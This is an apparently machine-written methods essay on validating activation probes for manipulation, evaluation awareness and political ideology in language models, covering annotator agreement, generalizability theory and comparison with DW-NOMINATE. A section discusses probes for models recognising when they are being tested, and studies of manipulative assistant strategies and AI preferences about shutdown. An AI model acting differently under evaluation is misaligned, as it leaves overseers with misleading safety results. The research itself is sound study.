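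A single text among hundreds is unlikely to be rated "essential", so the *content validity index* may suit a contrast set better. Experts rate each text's relevance from 1 to 4, and the text's index is the share who choose 3 or 4. If eight of ten experts do, the index is 0.8. The average across all the texts is the index for the whole set. The experts should rate the negatives on the same scale, without knowing which group a text comes from. A negative with an index of 0.7 probably belongs among the positives, unless the experts are using a different definition from the researcher's.

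A high average relevance score does not establish coverage, because a set made up entirely of guilt-tripping could score 1 while missing five of the six facets. The experts therefore also need to assign each text to a facet and say what is missing. Akbulut and colleagues consulted their experts about which cues to prioritise, which helps with the facet list but does not show whether a particular set of texts represents those cues well.

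Researchers also need to report how much annotators agree, but raw percentages can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. If two annotators each label 90% of texts manipulative at random, they will agree on about 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (A − C)/(1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. In *What People Choose Not to Say*, the 83% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.782, which implies chance agreement of about 22%.

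How reliable manipulation labels appear can depend on which statistic is used to correct agreement for chance. Contro and colleagues had three annotators label each of 100 conversations, and reported both Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1. Alpha was 0.61 and AC1 was 0.80 for whether a conversation was manipulative at all, but 0.24 and 0.76 for emotional blackmail. They prefer AC1 because alpha can be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the other, as in their data. A contrast set with equal numbers of manipulative and non-manipulative examples largely avoids this problem for the main label, but rare tactics may still be affected. By either measure, annotators agreed much less about guilt-tripping (alpha 0.23, AC1 0.36) and gaslighting (alpha 0.38, AC1 0.24) than about manipulation in general. These labels are therefore a reasonable basis for one overall manipulation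 direction, but a weak basis for a separate gaslighting direction.

Even when raters agree well, they can be making the same mistake. Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other but only at about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details, because both treated negative words as a sign of rejection. Annotators of manipulation could make a similar mistake with anger. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five college students labeled dialogue from reality television with a kappa of 0.429. They found manipulation through anger or shaming relatively easy to label, but had difficulty with accusation, denial and feigned innocence.

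Discarding the texts on which annotators disagree is therefore risky. *CLAIM* (2025), a study of manipulation in courtroom dialogue, used labels that its own team made with help from language models, and tried to keep only the texts with majority consensus. Suppose that half of all manipulative dialogues are angry, and that annotators reach consensus on 90% of the angry ones but only 50% of the calm ones. After filtering, 64% of the remaining manipulative dialogues are angry, so the direction captures more anger even though the labels are cleaner.

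### Four sources of examples

Experts can write short scenarios, or *vignettes*, such as the four gym messages, and control nearly every attribute. The cost limits how many they can write, and a small group of authors will have writing habits. If they tend to give manipulative characters longer sentences, the direction will partly reflect sentence length. They may also write textbook cases that are easier to recognise than real manipulation. Having each author write equal numbers of positive and negative examples reduces the effect of differences between authors, but not of habits they all share.

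Natural text with human labels is more varied, but its positive and negative examples are not matched, and the speakers' intentions are often unknown. How researchers select the text can also narrow the concept. Contro and colleagues describe an earlier dataset, MentalManip, whose creators searched film scripts using key phrases and a text classifier. The dataset probably misses manipulation that uses none of the expected phrases. Film dialogue also differs from real manipulation because scriptwriters usually want the audience to notice the manipulation, while real manipulators try to hide it.

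Language models can write thousands of balanced examples cheaply, but the examples reflect the generating model's concept of manipulation. Yue and colleagues started from a few handmade samples, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate most of their scenarios, and screened them down to 1,000. Thirteen models then played the assistant, with GPT-4o as the user, producing 13,000 dialogues. Two of the fifteen strategies, denying facts and doubling down, never appeared. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training strongly discourages such blatant behaviour. A contrast set drawn from these dialogues would contain no examples of either strategy, although people use both. The GPT-4o judge also read the assistant's private reasoning when scoring the dialogues, so some dialogues may have high scores for strategies that don't appear in the conversation.

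Simulated users are another source of distortion. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in conversations between models than in conversations with real participants, and think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently.

Role-play is the quickest method. The researcher tells a model to be manipulative in one condition and honest in the other, and uses the instruction as the label. *Don't Ask* notes that researchers also extract "persona vectors" for character traits this way and use them to monitor models during deployment. The weakness is that models don't always follow the instruction, and sometimes manipulate without being told to.

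In a study by Contro and colleagues of three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, annotators judged 84% of conversations manipulative when the instructions asked for a manipulative tactic, 75% when they asked only for persuasion, and 10% when they asked for helpfulness. In the additive model, contrasting the "manipulate" and "persuade" conditions gives manipulation a weight of only 0.84 − 0.75 = 0.09. Replacing "persuade" with "helpful" raises the weight to 0.74, but if helpful chatbots rarely push one option, the direction also includes the attempt to persuade, with a weight close to 1. Because neither contrast isolates manipulation, a better plan is to use only the "persuade" condition and compare the conversations that annotators judged manipulative with those they did not. Only a quarter of those conversations would be negatives, so the researcher would need to generate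 many more.

The gap between instruction and behaviour is even larger in single responses. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and, in one condition, told it to use specific manipulative cues. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one of the eight cues with this instruction, and 8.8% did without it. A researcher who compared average activations over all the responses in each condition would give the cues a combined weight of only about 0.22, the difference between the two rates. Roughly seven in ten of the responses labelled manipulative would contain none of the cues. A language model judged the responses, and it checked for only eight cues, so other forms of manipulation may have gone uncounted.

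The direction can also partly encode the role-play instruction. If the word "manipulate" is still in the prompt when the researcher records activations, the difference between the groups includes the effect of reading that word. The researcher can avoid this by removing the instructions and running only the finished conversations through the model.

### What existing probes contrast

The closest published work on conversations concerns persuasion. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on activations from Llama-3.2-3b, a small open model from 2024, using about 100 GPT-4o-written dialogues per class. One probe predicts whether the listener was persuaded. Another classifies the speaker's strategy as an appeal to logic, emotion or credibility, and five more predict personality traits.

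The outcome probe was tested on two datasets. In one, GPT models talk to each other, and the probe reached an AUROC of 1 at the second-to-last turn. In the other, people try to persuade each other to donate to charity, and the label is whether the listener decided to donate. There the probe did best around the middle of the conversation, where listeners usually state their decision, and worse towards the end. The difference illustrates a defect of generated text, since the decision in the GPT dialogues nearly always comes in the last one or two turns.

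In one human conversation, the probe's score drops sharply when the listener refuses to donate, but it rises again when the speakers part with phrases such as "Have a nice day!" Jaipersaud and colleagues conclude that the probe confuses friendly closing remarks with persuasion. Given the formula, a likely reason is that listeners who agree in the training dialogues are also more cheerful, which would add cheerfulness to the direction. In the test data, machine-written text is more common among the unsuccessful examples, because both datasets contained mostly successful persuasion and the researchers had GPT-4.1 write additional unsuccessful ones.

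The outcome probe covers none of the six facets of manipulation, because its labels describe the listener's decision and not the speaker's methods. The strategy probe comes closer, but an emotional appeal may be a truthful account of a famine or a calculated attempt to cause guilt, and an appeal to credibility may cite a real qualification or an invented one. The labels are also uncertain, since agreement between GPT-4 and a human annotator had a kappa of only 0.33. Jaipersaud and colleagues do not claim to measure manipulation and name it as a subject for future probes.

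*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) computes directions for personality traits in 14 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each trait, it uses 500 short first-person statements that express the trait and 500 that express its opposite. The traits include the Dark Tetrad, four socially harmful dispositions that include Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. A statement such as "I use people to get what I want" describes a manipulative person without manipulating anyone, so this contrast set does not cover the six facets either. Using the trait's opposite as the negative can also add an unrelated concept to the direction. If the negatives express kindness and the positives do not, kindness enters the direction with a weight of −1, and a manipulator who sounds kind may get a low score. Such directions may still be useful for steering, which is their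 purpose in that work, but they are poorly suited to detecting flattery.

Persuasive success is a tempting label because it is easy to observe, and recent models are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Frontier models shifted opinions on policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

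The models' advantage seems to have come mostly from the amount of information they supplied. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its lead over debaters with extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. A probe trained to separate the successful conversations from the others would therefore probably detect length and density of claims. Supplying many facts is compatible with rational persuasion, but it can mislead if the facts are false or one-sided, so these results do not establish that the models were honest.

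Akbulut and colleagues measured tactics and success separately, in nine studies with 10,101 participants. On public policy, telling Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative cues more than tripled their frequency but did not significantly change how many participants shifted their views or acted on them. Participants changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to guilt or fear, and more often in those that maligned other groups or sowed doubt about the person's surroundings. These correlations were not corrected for the number of tests, so the pattern for any single cue is tentative. They still count against using success as a substitute label, because a probe trained on success might give guilt-tripping a negative weight.

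Outcome data can still help if a researcher combines them with labels for tactics. Suppose she collects 100 conversations of each of four kinds: manipulative and successful, manipulative and unsuccessful, honest and successful, and honest and unsuccessful. Half of the manipulative conversations and half of the honest ones then succeed, so success alone doesn't distinguish the two groups. Neither do the cheerful goodbyes that follow success, if they are equally common in both. Collecting enough conversations of each kind would take deliberate effort, because some kinds, such as successful guilt-tripping, may be scarce in ordinary data.

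## Whether the score survives a change of wording

Even a contrast set that covers every facet of manipulation is only one of many that a researcher could have written for the same definition. If another set would give the same conversations different scores, the scores depend partly on the researcher's phrasing. Psychologists treat this as a reliability problem, and it limits validity because an unreliable score can't correlate strongly with anything.

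Reliability runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation in a score that would reappear if the researcher repeated the measurement with different but equally suitable choices. Random error in two measures pulls their correlation towards zero, an effect called *attenuation*:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose ideology and voting truly correlate at 0.8, an ideology probe has a reliability of 0.5, and the voting measure has a reliability of 0.9. The observed correlation will then be 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.54. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) calculates that a measure with a reliability of 0.40 can't show a correlation above √0.40, or about 0.63, even with an error-free criterion.

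The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If party names affect both the probe and its criterion, their correlation can be too high instead of too low. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that high reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

A probe's reliability can be usefully checked by comparing its scores on different wordings of the same content. Giving the same test twice is a simple check with people, but it reveals little about a probe, because a fixed model computes the same activations, apart from rounding, every time it processes the same text.

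Studies of models' answers suggest that wording matters a great deal for some measures and little for others. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) put US election survey questions to 33 models under a baseline role-play instruction and five rewordings of it. Answers under the rewordings agreed with the baseline answers at an average kappa of about 0.7. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), the model Jev-1.14 gave lower intelligence ratings to places with higher infant mortality, and the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.90 across rewordings of the prompt. But *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) found gender bias in BERT-large, a 2018 model, with indirect templates and none with direct ones.

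### Splitting the variance

Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced *generalizability theory* in 1963 to study several sources of error at once. A *facet* is any aspect of a measurement that could have been different, such as the wording or the test items. A researcher who scores every model with every wording on every set of items can estimate how much of the variance comes from each facet and from their interactions.

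Suppose model A scores 0.60 with one wording and 0.70 with another, while model B scores 0.70 and 0.80. The second wording raises both scores equally, so B stays ahead. If B instead scores 0.70 and 0.60, the models have the same average, but B leads with the first wording and A leads with the second. This interaction between model and wording makes any ranking based on a single wording arbitrary.

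The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the variance in observed differences between models that would hold up under new wordings and items:

Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mw)/k + σ²(mi)/n + σ²(res)/(kn)]

Here σ²(m) is the variance between the models' true averages over all suitable wordings and items. Averaging over more wordings, k, reduces the error from the interaction between model and wording, σ²(mw). Averaging over more item samples, n, reduces the error from the interaction between model and items, σ²(mi). Increasing either k or n reduces the error from the residual, σ²(res), which contains everything else. Researchers conventionally aim for a coefficient of 0.80.

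If σ²(mw) is nine times σ²(m) and the last two terms are negligible, the coefficient is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 with one wording, 0.5 with nine, and 0.8 with 36, however many items are added.

Eρ² is unaffected by shifts that are the same for every model, because they don't change the ranking. A second coefficient, Φ, counts them as error, so it suits decisions based on a fixed cut-off. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the difference with stereotypes about 34 regional identities. Switching the prompts from Chinese to English lowered GLM-5.2's average competence rating by 0.74, but the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83. The ranking of regions is usable in either language, but a rule such as "flag every region rated below 3" could flag quite different regions in each.

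### Thirty-six framings of one concept

The most detailed application of this theory to probes concerns *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers look for it in activations because a model that behaves differently under test would make safety evaluations misleading. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that probe scores rise with model size, while *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) reported the opposite relationship.

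In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) suspected that the choice of prompt could produce either result. He wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and placed each around identical task text. Pairing each evaluation framing with each ordinary-use framing gave 36 difference-of-means directions per model. He tested each direction on 400 other prompts labeled as testing or deployment. The score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3.

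The table shows the scores of four small open models from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family for three of the 36 directions. All three directions use the same evaluation framing, a statement that an oversight team is watching the session.

| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
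| Production service answering an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that evaluation awareness increases with model size if they used the first framing, but decreases if they used the third. Across all 36 directions, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

A correlation across four models can easily arise by chance, and Noël calculates that noise alone would produce this much sign-flipping 83% of the time. He therefore split the 400 prompts into halves and found that the slopes correlated at 0.78 between halves, or 0.87 after a standard correction for the smaller number of prompts in each half. So the slope for these four models depends reproducibly on the framing, but splitting the prompts can't show whether the same is true of four other models of the same sizes.

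Differences between the models account for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. With one framing and one sample of items, the generalizability coefficient (Eρ²) is 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to only 0.021, which implies the variance from the interaction between model and framing is roughly 47 times the variance between models. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, with the remaining error due to the limited number of items.

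The directions also changed with the framing. The *cosine* between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Across ten models from four families, directions that used the same pair of framings on different halves of the task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. That average includes pairs that share one of their two framings. In Noël's breakdown, 27.3% of the variance in direction is common to all the framings, so directions with no framing in common should have a cosine of only about 0.27.

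The near-perfect agreement within a framing partly results from the design. The task text is identical on both sides, so it largely cancels out, and a single task recovers almost the whole direction. In Manek's contrast set, where the items vary in wording, a direction from one item had a cosine of only 0.14. Splitting the examples in half, a common check of stability, can therefore give an excellent result when all the examples repeat one framing.

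Noël also varied details that published methods often leave out, such as which layers to search, whether to drop blank tokens before averaging, and whether to shorten long prompts. Twelve versions of the procedure fit the published description, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component. At one point, a different line-break encoding in the prompt file reversed the sign of a main result.

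The 400 test prompts also differed in format, with mostly synthetic multiple-choice questions as testing examples and real user requests as deployment examples. A classifier that only counted words could therefore separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. When Noël randomly flipped the labels in Manek's contrast set, the meaningless directions this produced still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) independently raised the same concern about format in Llama-3.1-8B.

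### How far to trust the estimates

The main variance estimates rest on only four models, which makes them very imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which applied generalizability theory to safety benchmarks with five models, obtained a coefficient of 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Noël gives no interval for his coefficient of 0.018. He repeated the analysis on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, where the coefficients for a single framing were 0.067 and 0.263, respectively. Both families had positive and negative correlations with size, although 83% were positive for OLMo-2. A single framing therefore has low reliability in all three model families, although the exact figure of 0.018 is specific to Qwen2.5.

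A low coefficient can also mean that the models hardly differ. The four Qwen2.5 scores, averaged over all the framings, span only 0.023. If the models are about equally aware of being tested, no probe could rank them reliably.

The framings also differ in more than wording. The evaluation framings include red-teaming, certification and a leaderboard, and the ordinary-use framings range from a private chat to an automated coding task. A model might reasonably represent these situations differently, so the results probably overstate the effect of a pure paraphrase. But they fairly represent the freedom researchers have in choosing framings, since the correlations reported by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek both fall within Noël's range.

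The work is a single-author preprint, and as of late 2026 no other group appears to have repeated the 36-framing design or published a reply. Noël's reanalysis gave mixed results. The positive relationship with model size that Chaudhary and colleagues found across 15 models fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 when he corrected for searching over many layers, but he could not run his stricter checks on their data.

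The closest parallel is a study of models' answers rather than their activations. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) tested eight models on 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and human oversight, using five question formats. In the five models with complete enough data, 87.6% of the model-specific variance depended on the format. The same analysis gave an average of 27.8% for simulated data with no format effect, so the method alone can't explain the result. Two formats that both asked for a choice agreed almost perfectly (0.99), but forced choice was unrelated to a format that asked how much the model would give up (0.01). Answers can therefore agree when a question is reworded within one format but disagree when the format changes. Reliability also varied by outcome, from a coefficient of 0 for weight deletion to 0.894 for human oversight, so one concept's unreliability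 is weak evidence about another's.

### What carries over to ideology and prejudice

The problem applies most directly to probes built from instructions. If the texts in one group all follow "speak as a conservative senator" and those in the other all follow "speak as a liberal senator", the direction includes whatever else those instructions evoke, such as an older speaker or a formal style. A different pair of instructions might evoke something else. Matching the groups for topic and length does not remove this dependence on the choice of instructions, and Noël's task texts were matched perfectly.

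Wording that both groups share is less of a problem, because it tends to cancel out. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, computed directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts from generated stories. They presented the same stories in five prompt formats, and in Qwen3-8B the directions from different formats had average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Both sides of each pair had the same format, whereas Noël changed the text that distinguished the sides. The template that Kim and colleagues used for every politician should therefore matter less than a role instruction would, although only a test with other templates can confirm this.

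Training a probe on new examples of a social concept could still produce a different direction, and resampling the old examples can't rule this out. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trains probes for six moral concerns, including fairness, on 32 pairs of moral and neutral sentences each. It then retrains each probe on 200 random resamples of its pairs and counts the original direction as stable if its average cosine similarity with the retrained directions exceeds 0.8. Every resample draws on the same pairs, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated from hand-written examples, so a direction could pass and still reflect that model's way of writing about fairness. Testing for this would require a second, independently written dataset.

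Noël's coefficient does not carry over to a probe that ranks texts within one model, because texts can range from a libertarian manifesto to a socialist one and so have a much larger true variance than four similar models. Different directions can also give similar rankings. Scherbakov and colleagues independently computed directions from only eight stories per side. These directions had cosines of 0.39 to 0.47, yet typically separated new stories with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93.

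Perpendicular directions, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), rank texts identically if their activations always rise together. This can happen when the properties they respond to occur together in the texts. If the first direction responds to free-market views and the second to Republican vocabulary, they will give similar scores to most party speeches but different scores to a speech by a Democrat who wants lower taxes. The scored texts need to include such cases, or the score will look more reliable than it is.

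Claims that compare models, such as "larger models are more prejudiced", are much closer to the case Noël studied. Testing them requires several framings and many models.

Paraphrasing a sentence can also subtly change the social concept it expresses. "Abolish the inheritance tax" and "abolish the death tax" call for the same policy, but the second is a Republican slogan. Both should get the same score if ideology means economic policy, but the difference in wording is relevant if it means party identity. In that case, a researcher who counts the resulting difference in scores as error is using the wrong definition of ideology to measure reliability.

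### A design for an ideology probe

Suppose a researcher wants to score statements for "support for less government intervention in the economy". A workable first study could use one model and vary the following choices.

| Choice | Versions |
|---|---|
| Contrast set | Ten authors each answer the same 50 policy questions once for and once against intervention |
| Format | Five authors write plain statements, and five write role instructions from which the model generates the answers |
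| Scored statements | 200 new statements, each in three wordings that keep the policy position |
| Procedure | Two layers, and activations from the last token or averaged over all tokens |

Each author's two sets of answers give one direction, so there are ten directions for each version of the procedure. The researcher can also pair one author's answers for intervention with another author's answers against it. This yields 90 more directions with almost no extra work, and these also reflect differences in style between authors. If they rank the statements very differently from the original ten, style matters a great deal. The 90 directions reuse the same texts, so they don't count as 90 more wordings. Noël's coefficient for his full design was 0.257 when he accounted for such reuse, and would have been 0.629 if he had treated the 36 pairs as independent.

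In the formula for Eρ², statements replace models, and the three wordings of each statement replace the item samples. Directions can differ in scale, so the researcher should standardise each direction's scores before computing the coefficient. Standardising hides differences in level, so anyone planning to use a cut-off also needs to check how many statements cross it under the original scores.

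Ten contrast sets is a reasonable start. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take nine framings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest, and he calculates ten from the OLMo-2 data. For the ideology probe, the pilot results can replace these figures. A coefficient of 0.80 requires the total error to be no more than a quarter of the variance between statements. If the other errors are small, the number of contrast sets needed is therefore four times the ratio σ²(sw)/σ²(s), where s stands for statements and w for contrast sets. The researcher needs two sets if the ratio is 0.5 and ten if it is 2.5. If the ratio is 10, the researcher would need forty sets and should doubt that they express one concept.

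Researchers should choose the main procedure and the standard for success before seeing any results. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, did this for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They required an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a clear advantage over shuffled labels, and wrote five paraphrases of each kind of objection. They had earlier found an effect in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model using single sentences, but it no longer held with the paraphrases.

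The published results should include the AUROC of every direction, the cosines between them, the variance shares, and Eρ² both for one contrast set and for the average of all ten, with intervals. They should also include the score from shuffled labels under the same procedure. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of how models respond to assertive prompts, likewise recommends reporting results for several wordings and their spread. Recomputing the main result with each author's examples left out in turn would show whether it depends on a single person's examples.

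Suppose the five plain-statement directions agree with each other, and so do the five role-instruction directions, but the two groups disagree. Averaging all ten would hide this disagreement, which is the most informative result. The plain-statement directions may capture the position expressed in a text, while the role-instruction directions capture the kind of person the model is imitating. The researcher should then keep two separately named scores and test which, if either, agrees with an established measure of ideology.

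## Agreement with established measures: political ideology

A probe can rank texts the same way under every wording and still rank them by the wrong property. To check for this, researchers compare its scores with a *criterion measure*, an established measure from outside the model. For US politicians, the usual criterion is DW-NOMINATE, which developed from a statistical model that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal published in 1985.

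### From roll calls to a position on a line

The only input is a table of roll-call votes, with a row for each legislator and a column for each vote. Suppose four legislators vote on three bills. Ann opposes all three, Ben supports only the first, Cara supports the first two, and Dan supports all of them. If they are placed on a line in that order, a single point per bill separates its supporters from its opponents. That point lies between Ann and Ben for the first bill, between Ben and Cara for the second, and between Cara and Dan for the third.

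Real votes are less consistent, so the model treats voting as partly random. A legislator is more likely to vote for whichever outcome, the bill or the status quo, is closer to her own position, which political scientists call her *ideal point*. The estimated ideal points are the ones that best reproduce the recorded votes.

*Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026), a thesis that extends probing from Congress to the European Parliament, describes the resulting scores. Each legislator gets two coordinates. The first is the liberal–conservative score, from −1 to 1, and the second captures divisions that vary with the period, such as those over region or race. A legislator's position can change linearly over a career, which puts scores from different Congresses on one scale. The Lincoln Daily News gives examples of the first coordinate: 0.85 for Ralph Norman of the House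 Freedom Caucus, −0.65 for Pramila Jayapal, who led the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and −0.05 for Joe Manchin, a maverick Democrat.

The calculation doesn't use the content of bills. Researchers call the first dimension "liberal–conservative" because of who is at each end, much as they name a sparse autoencoder's feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

Political scientists widely accept the scores as a summary of voting, but they dispute how far voting reveals ideology. Members also vote with their party out of loyalty, or under pressure from leaders who largely control which bills reach the House floor. If leaders hold back bills that would split their own side, each party's members appear to agree more than they do. A left-wing Democrat who opposes a compromise because it does too little casts the same vote as a Republican who thinks it does too much, so her score moves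 to the right.

Other measures of ideology place the same politicians differently. In Voteview Blog's *Alpha-NOMINATE Applied to the 114th House*, Barack Obama's declared positions on roll calls put him at about −0.34, next to mainstream Democrats such as Adam Schiff and Patty Murray. Organisations that code his statements on issues place him much further left. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians* (Wu, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) compared several measures with people's perceptions of senators' ideology. Scores built from a language model's comparisons of senators matched those perceptions better than DW-NOMINATE did, both overall and within each party. DW-NOMINATE is therefore a strong criterion for ideology defined by votes, but a weaker one for ideology defined by a politician's statements or by public perception.

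### Predicting lawmakers' scores from their names

Kim and colleagues chose the first of these meanings. Their 552 politicians came from the 116th Congress (2019–2021) and included replacements, non-voting delegates and the president. Each prompt asked for a statement and then began the reply with "In 2019" and the politician's name, so the activations were taken before the model generated any text.

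The probes read *attention heads*, parallel units within each layer that pass information between words. Kim and colleagues fitted each head's probe by ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ (y − w·h)² + λ‖w‖²

Here y is a lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score and h is the head's activations. The second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample. They set λ to 1 after trying seven values. They fitted each probe on a random half of the lawmakers, predicted the scores of the other half, and then swapped the halves.

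Linear probes on the best attention heads reached rank correlations of 0.854 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.846 in Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.861 in Vicuna-7b. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised these to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885. Nonlinear probes did about as well as linear ones. The baseline of about 0.15 for shuffled scores also comes from the best of about a thousand heads, so it indicates how high a correlation could result just from picking the best head.

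Another check replaced each score y with sin(10y), which scrambles the order of the lawmakers without being random. The best correlations fell to about 0.55, which Kim and colleagues interpret as evidence that linear probes can't fit every systematic label. But a probe that detected only party would also do worse on the scrambled label without failing completely, because the label still differs between the parties. A typical Democratic score of −0.38 becomes 0.61, and a typical Republican score of 0.51 becomes −0.93. This check therefore can't distinguish a party detector from an ideology detector.

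### What party alone would achieve

Kim and colleagues do not report how well a score based only on party would do, but this can be calculated. Ranking the lawmakers from most liberal to most conservative and rescaling the ranks to run evenly from 0 to 1 gives the ranks a variance of 1/12. If every Republican ranks to the right of every Democrat, the two parties' average ranks differ by exactly 1/2, whatever the share of Republicans, p.

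The party label is 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats. Its variance is p(1 − p), and its covariance with the ranks is p(1 − p)/2. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the rank correlation:

ρ = [p(1 − p)/2] / √[p(1 − p)/12] = √(3p(1 − p))

A list of party memberships alone would give a correlation of 0.866 for two equal parties and 0.862 for a 55–45 split. None of the three best heads exceeds 0.866. A correlation of 0.85 is therefore weaker evidence about ideology than it sounds.

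The probes may still contain more than party. The party label gives every member of a party the same value, but a probe gives each member a slightly different one, and a rank correlation counts those differences however small they are. If a probe separates the parties perfectly but orders members randomly within each, the correlation drops to 3p(1 − p), which gives the earlier figure of 0.75 for equal parties. If it also has a rank correlation of r within each party, the overall correlation is 0.75 + 0.25r, so a value of 0.854 requires an r of about 0.42.

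The best heads probably carry some information about differences within a party, though not necessarily about ideology. Voteview Blog's *An Update on House and Senate Polarization* notes that Southern Democratic senators are a bit more conservative than Northern ones, so a probe that picked up a senator's region would agree slightly better with the established measure among Democrats, even if it picked up nothing about policy. Picking up seniority or fame could have the same effect.

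The share of variance explained, or R², avoids the complication about ties, and by this measure party probably predicts the numerical scores better than the best single head does. Kim and colleagues report an R² of 0.82 to 0.83 for the best heads. Pew Research Center (2014) puts the average House Democrat at about −0.38 and the average House Republican at nearly 0.51. If the parties are equal in size, that gap of 0.89 alone creates a variance of 0.25 × 0.89², or about 0.198. A standard deviation of 0.15 within each party would add a variance of 0.0225, so party would explain 90% of the total. Party's share would fall to the probes' level only if the standard deviation within parties were about 0.2. Jayapal and Manchin, from opposite wings of the Democratic party, are only 0.60 apart, which suggests a smaller spread than that. The averages cover only the House and may not match the 116th Congress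 exactly.

Both calculations assume that the parties do not overlap, which has not always been true of Congress. Pew Research Center counts 144 House Republicans who were once less conservative than the most conservative Democrat, and 52 House Democrats who were less liberal than the most liberal Republican. By the 115th Congress, however, polarisation had reached its highest level since Reconstruction in both chambers, according to the Voteview Blog, and a plot of the 118th in Urban Milwaukee's *How Partisan Is Wisconsin's Congressional Delegation?* shows no overlap. The Congress that Kim and colleagues used fell between the 115th and 118th, and one or two overlapping members would hardly change the result.

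The obvious test is to compute the correlation separately for Democrats and Republicans. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Nourji reports this, although Nourji calls for analyses that control for party. The test would take little work, since the data and code from Kim and colleagues are public. The sample is also large enough to give a useful estimate. With about 275 lawmakers in each party, a correlation of 0.42 has a standard error of only about 0.05.

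A high overall correlation with vote-based scores doesn't show that a measure of ideology is accurate within each party. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026), a language model's predictions of ideology, made without a probe, correlate at 0.963 with vote-based scores across 225 Swiss members of parliament. Yet the model placed the Social Democrats further right than their votes do, and captured differences among them less well than differences within other parties.

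Nourji tested how much the name alone contributes. He repeated the original experiment and got best-head correlations of 0.854 for Llama-2, 0.881 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.833 for Qwen-2.5-7B. He then replaced the request for a political statement with an instruction to spell the politician's name backwards, and the correlations fell only to 0.771, 0.682 and 0.692. These values are close to the 0.75 that knowing only each politician's party would give, though other combinations of information could also produce them. The models may recognise the politicians, or they may infer their politics from the gender or ethnicity the names suggest, because women and ethnic minorities are more common among Democrats in Congress.

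The political prompt raised the correlation by 0.08 to 0.20. Part of this gain might come from a more precise representation of each politician's views, and part from party affiliation becoming easier to decode. Comparing the correlations within each party under both prompts would help separate these effects.

### News outlets as a second criterion

Kim and colleagues' strongest evidence against the concern about memorised scores is a test on 400 news outlets. They kept the same probes but changed the prompt to ask for a statement from a news source, and began the reply by naming the outlet. They compared the predictions of the 32 best heads with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts score individual articles. The correlations were 0.798 for Llama-2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna.

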